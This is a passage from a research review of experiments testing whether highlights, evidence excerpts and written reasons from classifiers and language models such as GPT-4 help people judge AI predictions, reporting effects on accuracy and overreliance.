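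An earlier study, *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), pointed in the same direction. It found that untrained raters were significantly better at spotting a system's errors when they saw a structured explanation linking phrases in the question to phrases in the evidence that referred to the same thing. González and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal and note that the study didn't compare these explanations with a confidence score.

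### Long stories and short passages

When people have the text in front of them, an excerpt can save them more reading if the text is long. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction, and gave readers 90 seconds with each, which was too short to read the whole story.

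The researchers first hired 14 experienced writers, who read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each using up to 500 characters and one to three supporting excerpts. When a reader chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers. Some had only the story, some also had the excerpts for both answers, and some had the story, the excerpts and the arguments. Clicking on an excerpt scrolled to that part of the story and highlighted it. Workers saw no machine prediction, so the experiment measured accuracy but not overreliance.

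The researchers chose wrong answers that were likely to tempt people. The table breaks down accuracy by who had found each wrong answer tempting in earlier tests.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | With excerpts | With excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a hurry | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who had read the whole story | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

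Excerpts raised accuracy by about four to ten points, and the median time fell from 69 to 54 seconds. They directed readers to the relevant passages, which readers could then judge for themselves. Arguments added more text but no further evidence, and accuracy was slightly lower than with excerpts alone. Parrish and colleagues conclude that arguments had no clear effect.

A survey of 91 participants supports this interpretation. Those who said they read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, whereas reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter distrusted the arguments and ignored them, some after an argument had misled them. Bansal and colleagues, who used law-school questions, had also found no benefit from written arguments.

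When there were no arguments, each additional excerpt for an answer raised the share of people choosing it by 2.8 percentage points. People may have treated the number of excerpts as evidence in itself, whatever the excerpts said, but the right answers may also have been easier to support.

The arguments may have failed because the writers couldn't respond to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but readers still did about equally well with and without them.

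Highlights can save much less reading when the passage is short. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) used encyclopaedia passages of 125 to 175 words, which most people can read in under a minute. Each passage contained the answer to its question, and participants judged whether the answer they saw was right.

Highlights came from people or from BERT. The researchers asked 40 people to answer questions and then either mark the words that explained their answer or explain it in writing. Those who marked words chose about 15 on average. For BERT's highlights, they used Integrated Gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network and divides the output score among the words. They showed only the 15 highest-scoring words so that BERT's highlights would look more like a person's.

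People and the machine often disagreed about which words mattered. The researchers measured overlap by averaging the machine's scores for the words a person marked, so it would be 100% if every marked word got the top score. Overlap was 22% for LRP and 24% for Integrated Gradients when the person and the machine were both right or both wrong. People tended to mark a few passages, while the machine's highlights were scattered across the text.

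In the main experiment, 136 other people each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. They saw one of nine displays, including two with no explanation and one that highlighted only the answer itself. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had produced them.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Participants rated human highlights as more helpful than machine highlights, but no more helpful than highlighting only the answer. Readers may only need the answer marked in the passage, because they can then read the sentence around it.

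Participants also rated explanations of right answers as more helpful, better in quality and less tiring to use than explanations of wrong answers. Accuracy depended strongly on whether the answer was right.

A highlight can support a wrong answer even when the right one is close by. In one example, BERT was asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death and answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty". LRP highlighted the nearby words "posthumously declared", which echo the question. A reader who looked only for a match between the question and the highlighted words might miss the mistake, but one who reread the whole sentence could find it, because the right answer, "Khagan", is at the start.

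Pafla and colleagues call this explanation confirmation bias. They suspect that people compare highlights with their own idea of what is relevant and accept the answer if the two match. Human highlights could then be especially misleading on wrong answers, because they came from people who had made the same mistake and marked the words that had convinced them.

The groups' averages fit this suspicion but are too imprecise to confirm it. Participants shown Integrated Gradients highlights were the most accurate, although they rated their highlights lowest for helpfulness and quality. Both groups without explanations were more accurate than those shown human highlights, LRP highlights or ChatGPT's written explanations. With as few as 15 people per group and eight answers each, a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance.

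People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to be less accurate. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of the study's design. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so anyone inclined to trust it would make more mistakes, whatever the highlights looked like.

### Trivia against the clock

Even a short text can be hard to check when there is hardly any time. In Quizbowl, a trivia competition, each question is a series of clues that appear word by word, from the most obscure to the easiest. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. They gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one.

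Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave players a machine partner that compared the clues with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions. It updated its guess after every four words. Players could receive up to three kinds of help:

- a list of the machine's ten best guesses, with scores
- excerpts from the documents that supported its top guess
- highlights on the words in the question that matched those documents

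The combination changed from question to question, and some questions came with no help. The analysis covered 30 experts, who competed with one another and answered 1,983 questions, and 30 online workers, who played alone and answered 600.

The most useful single aid was highlights for experts and excerpts for novices. Having both helped experts further, but not novices. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts know when they can safely look away from the question and can quickly tell whether an excerpt is relevant. Highlights demand less attention because they are on the words a player is already reading.

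On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the excerpt answered correctly before half of the question had appeared. Without the excerpt, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through. Another excerpt correctly pointed to Copernicus, but three experts rejected the machine's guess because of the phrase "not actually by him", which referred to a preface to his book.

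Without help, novices interrupted much later than experts. With help, they interrupted at about the same point but were still less accurate, so they were answering sooner than their knowledge justified. They gave more right answers early in the question, but they also followed misleading guesses that experts ignored. Checking a guess takes an expert almost no effort because they can compare it with what they already know. A novice has little to compare it with, and waiting for more clues takes time.

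This experiment can't isolate the effect of highlights on reliance, because players without the list of guesses didn't always see the machine's answer. An aid may have helped partly by hinting at that answer. González and colleagues add that the machine was much more accurate than its users, so following it more often would have helped anyway.

A later version, described in *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022), always displayed the machine's guess and used a trained program to choose which other aids to show each player on each question. The program could show or hide highlights in the question, excerpts, highlights in the excerpts, alternative guesses and Autopilot, a signal that recommended answering when the machine's top guess was far enough ahead of the next one. These options gave 20 possible displays.

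The program used the machine's confidence, the player's record and the question to predict how well the player would do with each display, and it updated its predictions after every question. It mostly chose displays that had worked well, but sometimes tried others to gather data on them. Scoring rewarded speed as well as accuracy, with a correct answer earning 0.3 points halfway through a question but only 0.05 at the end.

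Twenty experts played 144 questions and 20 online workers played 60. In both groups, players had higher average scores when the program chose which aids to show them than when they saw every aid, a random selection, or only the Autopilot signal. With chosen aids, experts also scored higher than the machine playing alone, while online workers only matched it and scored only slightly higher than online workers who saw every aid.

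For experts, the program eventually ranked highlights in the question first, followed by excerpts and then alternative guesses. It had initially ranked the alternatives first, and it took about 60 questions to settle on the new order. The online workers played only 60 questions in total, so the program may have had too little time to adapt to them. The 20 workers were also split across five conditions, with only about four people in each.

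Players with Autopilot scored lower than they would have by following its advice. Feng and Boyd-Graber take this as a sign that people weren't following the machine blindly. But ignoring good advice also lowers a score, so the result doesn't show that players knew when to overrule the machine. The score combines speed with accuracy and doesn't separate the machine's right guesses from its wrong ones. No experts played without help, so the experts' success against the machine doesn't prove complementary performance.

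### Easy checks that give the wrong answer

Most of these results fit the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Evidence helped when people would otherwise have had to search for information or read a 5,000-word story, but had no detectable benefit when the whole passage took less than a minute to read. The beer review results also fit, since people could judge the reviews by simply reading them. However, the experiments differed in their tasks, participants and explanations, and none of the text experiments kept the same excerpt and varied only how much reading it saved.

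The result for the one-sentence summary in González and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain by the effort of checking. The researchers wrote the summary by hand to include more relevant information than the quoted sentence at the same length. They expected it to work better, but accuracy was significantly lower, at 71.3% compared with 75.6%. People took about as long to decide with either version, but more of them considered the summary too long, which might mean that it was harder to follow. If so, it did take more effort to check, but almost any failure could be explained by assuming extra effort afterwards.

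A clearer exception is the wrong answers people accepted after hearing or reading a short piece of evidence. Participants were frequently misled on about 30% of the questions. González and colleagues examined these questions and found that in 60–65% of cases the evidence made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. For example, the system answered a question about the patron saint of adoptive parents with Saint Anthony of Padua, at 37% confidence. Its evidence described him as a Portuguese priest and friar and never mentioned adoption. The right answer was Saint William of Perth.

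In another 30–35% of cases, the evidence shared words with the question, as in the baseball example. Many people accepted "30" even though the right number was in the same sentence.

These checks took little effort, so effort doesn't explain why they failed. The simplified formula assumes that a check always leads to the right answer. If it does so only with probability q, checking is worth qV − k, and a shorter or clearer excerpt can reduce k without increasing q. In the Saint Anthony example, a reader has to notice that the evidence leaves out the one fact that matters. Highlighting "Saint" and "Padua" would make the sentence quicker to read but wouldn't make the missing fact easier to notice.

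## Unfamiliar texts and highlights that people can change, 2021–2026

People often use a classifier on texts unlike those it was trained on. For example, they might use one trained on reviews of Chicago hotels to judge reviews of New York hotels. Researchers call such texts out-of-distribution, and texts that resemble the training data in-distribution. Classifiers tend to make more mistakes on out-of-distribution texts because patterns from the training data may no longer hold. Someone who judges a text from general knowledge doesn't depend on those patterns and might notice when the classifier misapplies one.

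Most experiments give people few classifier errors to correct. Researchers usually divide one collection at random, train the classifier on the larger part and test people on the rest, as Lai and Tan did with hotel reviews. Liu and colleagues argue that this shows the classifier at its best, because the test texts are so similar to the training texts.

### Short biographies as unfamiliar texts

Liu and colleagues tested this idea with online biographies. Participants had to decide whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor, professions that a classifier easily confuses.

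The researchers used length to create unfamiliar texts. They trained a linear classifier only on biographies of at least 281 characters and treated shorter ones as out-of-distribution. They chose the cut-off that produced the largest drop in accuracy. They had also considered dividing the biographies by gender, but the classifier's accuracy then differed by only 3%.

The experiment had 1,296 participants in six groups of 216. Each person judged ten long and ten short biographies, drawn at random from pools of 180. One group had no help. The other five first studied five training biographies with one of two displays:

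- The static display showed the predicted profession and highlighted the ten most important words, in pink if they favoured the prediction and in blue if they counted against it.
- The interactive display also let people delete a word and see whether the prediction changed. A slider set the number of highlighted words, and a table listed the weight of every word.

For the test biographies, these groups had the same display as in training, a simpler one or no help.

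| | Long biographies (in-distribution) | Short biographies (out-of-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 63.5% | 68.4% |
| Classifier alone | 84.1% | 76.6% |
| Classifier's lead | 20.6 points | 8.2 points |

The classifier's lead over people was 12.4 points smaller on short biographies, because the classifier was 7.5 points less accurate on them and people were 4.9 points more accurate. The texts unfamiliar to the classifier were therefore easier for people, although nobody had chosen them for that reason.

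No group achieved complementary performance. With or without help, people were significantly less accurate than the classifier on both kinds of biography. On long biographies, the three groups that saw predictions and highlights during the test were significantly more accurate than the three that didn't. Most of these differences were also significant on short biographies, but on those the groups with help chose the classifier's wrong answers significantly more often. No group saw predictions without highlights, so the experiment can't show how much the highlights contributed.

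### Why agreement was higher on the short biographies

Liu and colleagues expected people to agree with the classifier less on out-of-distribution cases, because it makes more mistakes there. This happened in two other tasks, in which people used a short table of facts to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. The researchers had trained those classifiers on older defendants, and agreement was about ten points lower for young defendants.

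With biographies, people generally agreed with the classifier more often on the short, unfamiliar texts than on the long ones. The difference was always less than four points, usually less than two, and statistically significant only in the group that had the static display throughout. When the classifier was right, people agreed with it significantly more often on short biographies in five of the six groups. When it was wrong, only one group showed a significant difference between short and long texts.

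Liu and colleagues suggest that confidence explains this. A long biography may make people confident enough in their own answer to reject a correct prediction, while a short one may give them so little information that they rely on the classifier. In pilot interviews, participants were more confident about professions than about defendants, because they could relate to the task and the biographies contained more of the information they needed.

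This can't be the whole explanation, because the same difference on right predictions appeared in people who had no help and so never saw a prediction they could overrule or turn to (p < 0.001). They matched the classifier's right answers more often on short biographies because they got more of those biographies right. Some of the higher agreement in the other groups probably has the same cause. In the crime tasks, by contrast, young defendants were harder for both people and the classifier, which makes agreement less likely.

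It isn't clear why people found short biographies easier. Longer texts may contain more details that also fit other professions. A difference in length makes a text only mildly unfamiliar. A short biography of a surgeon uses much the same vocabulary as a long one, so the experiment provides little evidence about texts on a new subject or in a new style, where a familiar word might mean something different. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases is usually more gradual than in their design, and suggest that future displays could show people how similar a text is to the training data.

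### Easy and hard biographies

A text can be unfamiliar to a classifier and still be easy for a person, so difficulty has to be tested separately. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) used short biographies from the same collection and the same five professions. Its classifier, a logistic regression, was 89% accurate. LIME highlighted the words that most influenced each prediction and those that counted most against it.

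They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no help:

difficulty = 1 − (s − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Here s is the share of people who chose the most common answer. If everyone chooses the same profession, the difficulty is 0. If 60% choose the same one, the difficulty is 0.5. If people guess at random among the five professions, s is about 0.2 and the difficulty is about 1. The score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is right, so a biography that leads everyone to the same wrong answer counts as easy.

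Zhang and colleagues wanted biographies that the classifier got wrong but on which people would not make the same mistake on their own. They had 12 volunteers judge 30 biographies that the classifier had misclassified. They removed 11 on which the volunteers' most common answer matched the classifier's, then chose 14 of the rest.

In the main experiment, 200 people judged nine of these biographies without help. They then judged 19 biographies while seeing the classifier's predicted profession, which was right for 14 and wrong for five. In this second part, 97 people also saw highlights and 103 did not. Participants received no feedback and did not know how accurate the classifier was.

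The table gives the estimated chance that an average participant chose the classifier's wrong answer, calculated from the coefficients of Zhang and colleagues' statistical models.

| Difficulty | No help | Predicted label | Predicted label and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (below 0.25) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (0.25–0.5) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Seeing a wrong label made people more likely to choose it even when the biography was easy. Highlights appear to have undone about half of this harm on easy biographies, but on hard ones they made no difference or slightly increased it.

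Zhang and colleagues explain that readers can check highlights only if they already have their own answer to compare them with. One of the easiest biographies describes a woman with a degree in elementary education who began her career at an elementary school. The classifier called her a professor, and most readers would recognise the error whichever words it highlighted. One of the hardest describes the founder of a centre that uses movement to help children overcome learning difficulties. The classifier answered "psychologist" when the correct answer was "teacher", but no highlight could show readers which was right. This difficulty also differs from that of the mazes Vasconcelos and colleagues used to study the effort of checking, because a person who tries hard enough can always solve a maze.

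The statistical support is weaker than the table may suggest. Over all 14 biographies, the effect of highlights on agreement with wrong predictions changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039). Their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118), and none of the separate comparisons within the easy, medium and hard groups was significant. The easy and hard groups had only three biographies each. The comparison for the easy group used roughly 100 judgements per display, so a few unusual sentences could have had a large effect.

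For the hard biographies, about half of the answers people gave without help already matched the classifier's wrong answer, so much of their later agreement with it may have been a mistake they would have made anyway rather than overreliance.

Another gap is that Zhang and colleagues analysed only the classifier's wrong predictions, so on easy texts, highlights may have helped people recognize errors or just made them less willing to accept any label.

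Zhang and colleagues suggest using highlights where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. That fits their results, although Carton and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from highlights on toxic comments. For harder decisions, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving people information about the subject instead of the classifier, such as medical literature relevant to a diagnosis.

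### Whether control over the display improved decisions

Liu and colleagues built an interactive display because readers who learn little from looking at highlights might learn more by experimenting with the text. Readers could delete "PhD" from a biography, for example, and see whether the prediction changed from "professor" to "teacher".

For both long and short biographies, people with the interactive display were not significantly more accurate than people with the static one, and they followed wrong predictions about as often. Across all three tasks, participants took about 12 minutes with interactive displays and seven without them, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

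In the pilot study, some of the 15 participants barely used the controls, while others used them extensively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers then added a video and reminders, but better instructions may not have solved the problem. Deleting "PhD" shows that the classifier relied on the word, which the highlight had already indicated. The reader still has to decide whether the person teaches at a university or a school.

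Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, let people influence the highlights instead of the text. They note that people rarely list every cause when they explain something, but select the ones that seem relevant to the listener. Feature attribution does not include this selection step. As a hypothetical example, if a sentiment classifier gives weight to both "dull" and "Friday", the software may highlight both.

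In their method, people first show which words they consider relevant in a small sample of reviews. A second model learns from these choices to predict which words readers would consider relevant in a new review. The display then gives priority to words that influenced the classifier and that the second model predicts readers would find relevant. It would probably still emphasize "dull" but not "Friday".

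Lai and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which people judged the sentiment of reviews. In the first, 118 participants gave input for their own highlights by either choosing any words they liked or criticizing the classifier's choices. In the second, 161 participants saw highlights based on the choices of a panel of similar users. The researchers report evidence that selective highlights improved decisions compared with ordinary highlights and reduced overreliance. They attribute some of the benefits to the opportunity to give input, not just to the resulting highlights.

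The reduction in overreliance is surprising in one respect, because selection makes strange highlighted words such as "Friday" less visible, and these words could alert a reader to a bad prediction. Lai and colleagues notice a similar tension, since people rarely explain their own reasoning to help others find its flaws.

The selected words may have told readers something about the review itself. Lai and colleagues found that selective highlights corresponded better to the right answer than ordinary ones did. Words that people consider relevant to sentiment are often good evidence of it, so when the classifier wrongly called a review positive, the words that remained prominent may have included a complaint. The highlights would then have helped readers partly by showing them what people considered relevant, which could be useful but is different from helping them inspect the classifier's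 reasons.

### Editing reviews to learn what the classifier uses

People could understand a model better without immediately making better decisions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding separately. In sessions of about 90 minutes, its 173 participants worked with hotel reviews from the collection that Lai and Tan had used.

For each review, participants first guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence in its answer by editing the text, and could watch the confidence score change as they edited. They were not allowed to change the guest's experience of the hotel. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent an unfriendly member of staff.

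Each person edited 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Most groups saw highlights on the training reviews, and these changed with every edit. Nobody saw highlights on the test reviews, so success there depended on what people had learned. Students in Hase and Bansal's study had found it hard to remember explanations from one phase to the next, so Arora and colleagues placed a test review after every two training reviews.

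Arora and colleagues used two classifiers, a linear one and BERT. For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients. Others saw the word weights of a linear imitator, a simple model trained to copy BERT's answers on about 13,700 additional reviews. The imitator gave the same answer as BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. One group also saw the imitator's 20 strongest words for each label.

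| Classifier and highlights in training | Correct guesses of the label | Fall in confidence, test reviews | Label reversed, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no highlights | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, no highlights | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
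| BERT, imitator's word weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT, imitator's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No kind of highlight significantly improved people's guesses, which stayed only slightly better than chance. This was true even for the linear classifier, whose highlights were faithful.

Differences were clearer in the editing task. People who had seen both the imitator's weights and its word list lowered BERT's confidence significantly more than people who had seen no highlights. The imitator's weights alone had a borderline effect, and LIME and Integrated Gradients had no detectable benefit once the highlights were gone. For the linear classifier, the improvement is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text but only at the 10% level according to its table, which gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 points.

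The effects were larger while people could still see the highlights. With the linear classifier's weights on screen, participants reversed 36.7% of its labels, compared with 8.2% without them. They clearly paid attention to the highlights, since the most strongly highlighted 20% of words received about 40% of all edits, twice their share if edits had been spread evenly.

The imitator's highlights may have worked best because, unlike LIME's, they gave a word the same weight in every review, as the linear classifier's highlights had in the 2020 tutorial experiments. This result fits poorly with the idea that highlights should be as faithful as possible, since the most helpful ones described a different model from the one that made the predictions.

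Participants seem to have learned which words would change the score without learning how all the words in a review combine to produce a label. The list gave one group such words to use, and about one in five of that group's edits included a word from it.

The experiment by Arora and colleagues shows that people can learn something about a model from highlights. It doesn't show whether they can use what they learn to make better decisions, because no one had to decide whether a review was really fake. Knowing how to lower BERT's confidence might help a reader notice a prediction that depends on one weak word, but it would also help a fraudster get a fake review past the classifier.

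### How useful and accurate the tools seemed

People's ratings of these tools often differed from the measured effects. In Liu and colleagues' crime tasks, a significantly larger share of people said the AI's help was useful when they had the interactive display, although it didn't make them more accurate. With biographies, the share was also highest with this display, but the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that people value interaction more when the task is unfamiliar and difficult.

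In Lai and colleagues' experiments, selective highlights consistently made people feel that they understood the model better. People who had provided their own input also found the AI more useful, but they had a higher workload. Participants were rating their own understanding, and a test like Arora and colleagues' might give a different result. A display that makes puzzling words less prominent will probably feel easier to understand even if readers know less about what the classifier did.

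People might also trust a classifier more if they can correct its reasons. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested this with a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It highlighted the five words that contributed most to each answer.

The researchers gave the classifier faults that people could notice. They trained it on the first 70% of each textbook, so its training data lacked words that appeared only in later chapters. This mattered most for history, because that book was chronological and its later chapters covered different events. The researchers also reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", which made the classifier treat these words as signs of history. The classifier was right on 80% of the passages that participants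 saw.

One group only reviewed the answers. A second corrected wrong labels and rated how relevant the five words were. A third also replaced or reordered the words to make its own list of the five most relevant. The researchers told the second and third groups that the classifier would learn from their corrections, and paused for 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The classifier never changed, so any effect had to come from giving feedback rather than from using a better classifier.

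Honeycutt and colleagues ran the experiment with 144 online workers and repeated it with 94 students, this time varying the order of the passages. In both versions, correcting labels or words had no significant effect on participants' trust in the system, their estimates of its accuracy or their ratings of how relevant its highlights were.

In both versions, participants' estimates of the system's accuracy rose significantly from the first round to the third, and the students also rated its highlighted words as more relevant by the end. A belief that their corrections were working can't fully explain this, because the groups did not differ significantly, and those who only reviewed answers had no reason to expect any change. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants may have adjusted their own idea of which words mattered to match the system's.

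## Highlights and written reasons from language models, 2023–2026

Feature attribution methods such as LIME produced most of the highlights in the experiments so far. A language model can highlight evidence without such a method by rewriting the text with tags around certain phrases, which software then displays in colour. A highlighted phrase may not have influenced the model's answer, and the same is true of words that a model quotes as evidence.

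A language model can also give its reasons in sentences. Written reasons can explain why a word matters, but they can make a wrong answer sound well argued.

### Highlights and written reasons in one experiment

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested both highlights and written reasons on a task from tutor training. Participants read a tutor's praise for a student who has solved a maths problem and decide whether it is effective. Effective praise is sincere and prompt, names something specific and credits the student's effort rather than ability. "Good job" is ineffective because it could apply to anything.

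Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had labelled 216 such responses from a simulated exercise. GPT-4 received guidelines and a few labelled examples, and its best version labelled 88% of them correctly. For each response, it also wrote a reason and produced a copy with tags around the parts that met the standard for effective praise.

The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific. After some training in what makes praise effective, everyone judged 20 responses with each of five displays. The researchers fixed GPT-4's accuracy at 80% in every set. In three of its four errors per set, GPT-4 labelled an effective response ineffective.

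The table averages the results for the two groups, weighted by their size. These averages are calculated from the published figures.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Errors where GPT-4 was wrong | Errors where GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 70.5% | 52.6% | 23.7% |
| Label | 72.3% | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Label and highlights | 73.5% | 72.4% | 15.0% |
| Label and written reason | 73.7% | 77.4% | 13.5% |
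| Label, highlights and written reason | 74.9% | 77.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4 alone | 80% | 100% | 0% |

For people who saw a label, the last two columns are overreliance and underreliance. Written reasons raised overreliance by about 6 points and lowered underreliance by about 3 (p = 0.004 for each). Highlights raised overreliance by about 1 point and lowered underreliance by about 2, but neither change was significant (p = 0.48 and p = 0.13).

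People were significantly more accurate with GPT-4's help than without it, but under every display they remained less accurate than GPT-4 itself, which was right 80% of the time. Neither highlights nor written reasons improved accuracy significantly over the label alone. Written reasons made people follow GPT-4 more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy slightly because GPT-4 was usually right. The same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy if GPT-4 had been right less than about two thirds of the time.

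Much of the overreliance would have occurred without any explanation. People working alone already misjudged 52.6% of the responses that GPT-4 got wrong, so these were hard for people too. Showing people GPT-4's label raised that figure by 18 percentage points, about three times the effect of written reasons.

Highlights had little effect, possibly because GPT-4 marked only the parts of a response that met the standard. A response it labelled ineffective may therefore have had few highlights or none, like the harmless comments in Carton and colleagues' toxicity experiment. Three quarters of GPT-4's errors were responses wrongly labelled ineffective, so when it was wrong, readers would often have had little or no highlighted text to dispute.

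The highlights did not save time either. People took 6 to 7 seconds per response with only the label and 11 to 13 seconds with highlights, slightly longer than with written reasons. They could already judge a response so quickly without highlights that there was little reading time to save. Chen and colleagues add that participants in an experiment may take unusual care, and that a busy teacher might skip the explanations.

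### Experienced tutors and novices

Tutors and novices used the advice differently. In this table, the figures with AI are averages over the four displays that included a label.

| | Tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Overreliance | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Underreliance | 18.1% | 10.8% |

Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts who overrode correct advice, perhaps because they were sceptical or confident in their own judgement. The tutors followed wrong advice less often than novices did, but they also rejected more of the correct advice, which was much more common. With highlights alone, novices were 5.5 points more accurate than tutors, a significant difference. With written reasons alone, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance.

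Calling these tutors "experts" may overstate their skill. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they were no more accurate than the novices, who had received the same training for the task. The novices were much older (39 on average) and came from a website for paid participants, so something other than tutoring experience may explain the difference in reliance. The evidence that novices gained more from the AI is weak, because the difference between the two groups' gains was not significant (p = 0.34).

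Neither tutors nor novices were good at telling GPT-4's right labels from its wrong ones. Without AI, people's answers matched its right labels about 24 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, because people knew some of the answers. Once they saw the labels, this gap shrank to about 12 points for tutors and 10 for novices.

### Explaining what a post implies

Written reasons may have a clearer advantage with insinuations, which often contain no offensive word to highlight. One example is telling a woman to let one of the boys carry a box because it is too heavy for her. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested short explanations that name the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies, in this example that women are physically weak. For a harmless post that looks toxic, the explanation might be that the writer swears but expresses no prejudice.

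The researchers asked 454 online workers to act as moderators and judge 30 posts. Workers chose among four options, from allowing a post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. One group saw explanations written by GPT-3.5, and another saw explanations written by two of the researchers.

| What workers saw | Subtly toxic | Harmless but looks toxic | Easy | All posts |
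|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| Machine explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Expert explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

On subtly toxic posts, expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and machine explanations by 2.4. With about 114 workers per group and ten such posts each, a difference of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. Workers with machine explanations also scored about two points lower than workers with no help on harmless posts that looked toxic, so the two groups had the same overall accuracy.

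GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a genealogy site are the same thing, and GPT-3.5 described it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Of the workers who saw this explanation, 39.8% flagged the post, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation and 60.0% of those who saw the expert explanation.

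The explanations named a targeted group only when they presented a post as toxic, so a wrong explanation also gave workers the wrong answer. The expert explanations always indicated the right answer, but workers who had them identified only 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts as toxic, so they can't have been copying every answer. Two of the researchers had selected the hard posts, and two wrote the expert explanations, so some of the gain may have come from workers learning the researchers' own standard for what counts as toxic.

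Workers took about 15 seconds per post with explanations and 10.6 seconds without. Showing workers only the name of the targeted group, usually one or two words, added about four seconds, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as time spent thinking rather than reading. Only the expert explanations raised overall accuracy, but about 77% of workers with machine explanations said these made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% of those with expert explanations. No group saw highlights, so the experiment can't show how written explanations compare with highlighted words.

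### Colours that link an answer to its question

A language model can also use highlights to show where each part of a long answer came from. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called highlighted chain of thought. A chain of thought is a worked solution that a model writes before its final answer. In this method, the model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the places in its solution that use them. If a puzzle asks how quickly a pair of "permanently infertile" lions will multiply, that phrase might appear in the same colour in the question and the solution.

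The prompt contains eight examples of tagged questions and answers, based on ones the researchers had tagged by hand. They marked a phrase as a key fact if the question couldn't be answered without it. This criterion relies on a person's judgement of what the question needs, unlike the deletion tests for faithfulness.

Across five language models, tagging improved accuracy by two to three points on average in most types of task, and scrambling the tags in the examples lowered it by about two points. This suggests that writing the tags helps a model keep track of the facts, but it doesn't show that any particular coloured phrase determined an answer.

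To test the effect on people, Nguyen and colleagues selected 120 tagged solutions to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, half of them wrong. They made a second version of each without the tags, so the two versions differed only in colour. Sixty-three students each saw either tagged or untagged solutions and judged whether ten answers were right, with up to two minutes per question.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
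|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Average time per question | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Students decided about a quarter faster with highlights but accepted far more wrong answers. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers shrank from 51 percentage points to 39, so the highlights made them worse at telling the two apart.

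The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so at these rates highlights lowered people's accuracy from about 75.5% to 69.7%. Nguyen and colleagues note that models are usually right more than half the time, and estimate that highlights would still improve people's accuracy on real collections of questions. By the formula for two-label tasks, this requires a model that is right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would raise human accuracy by about 3 points, but people would still miss many more of the model's errors than without highlights.

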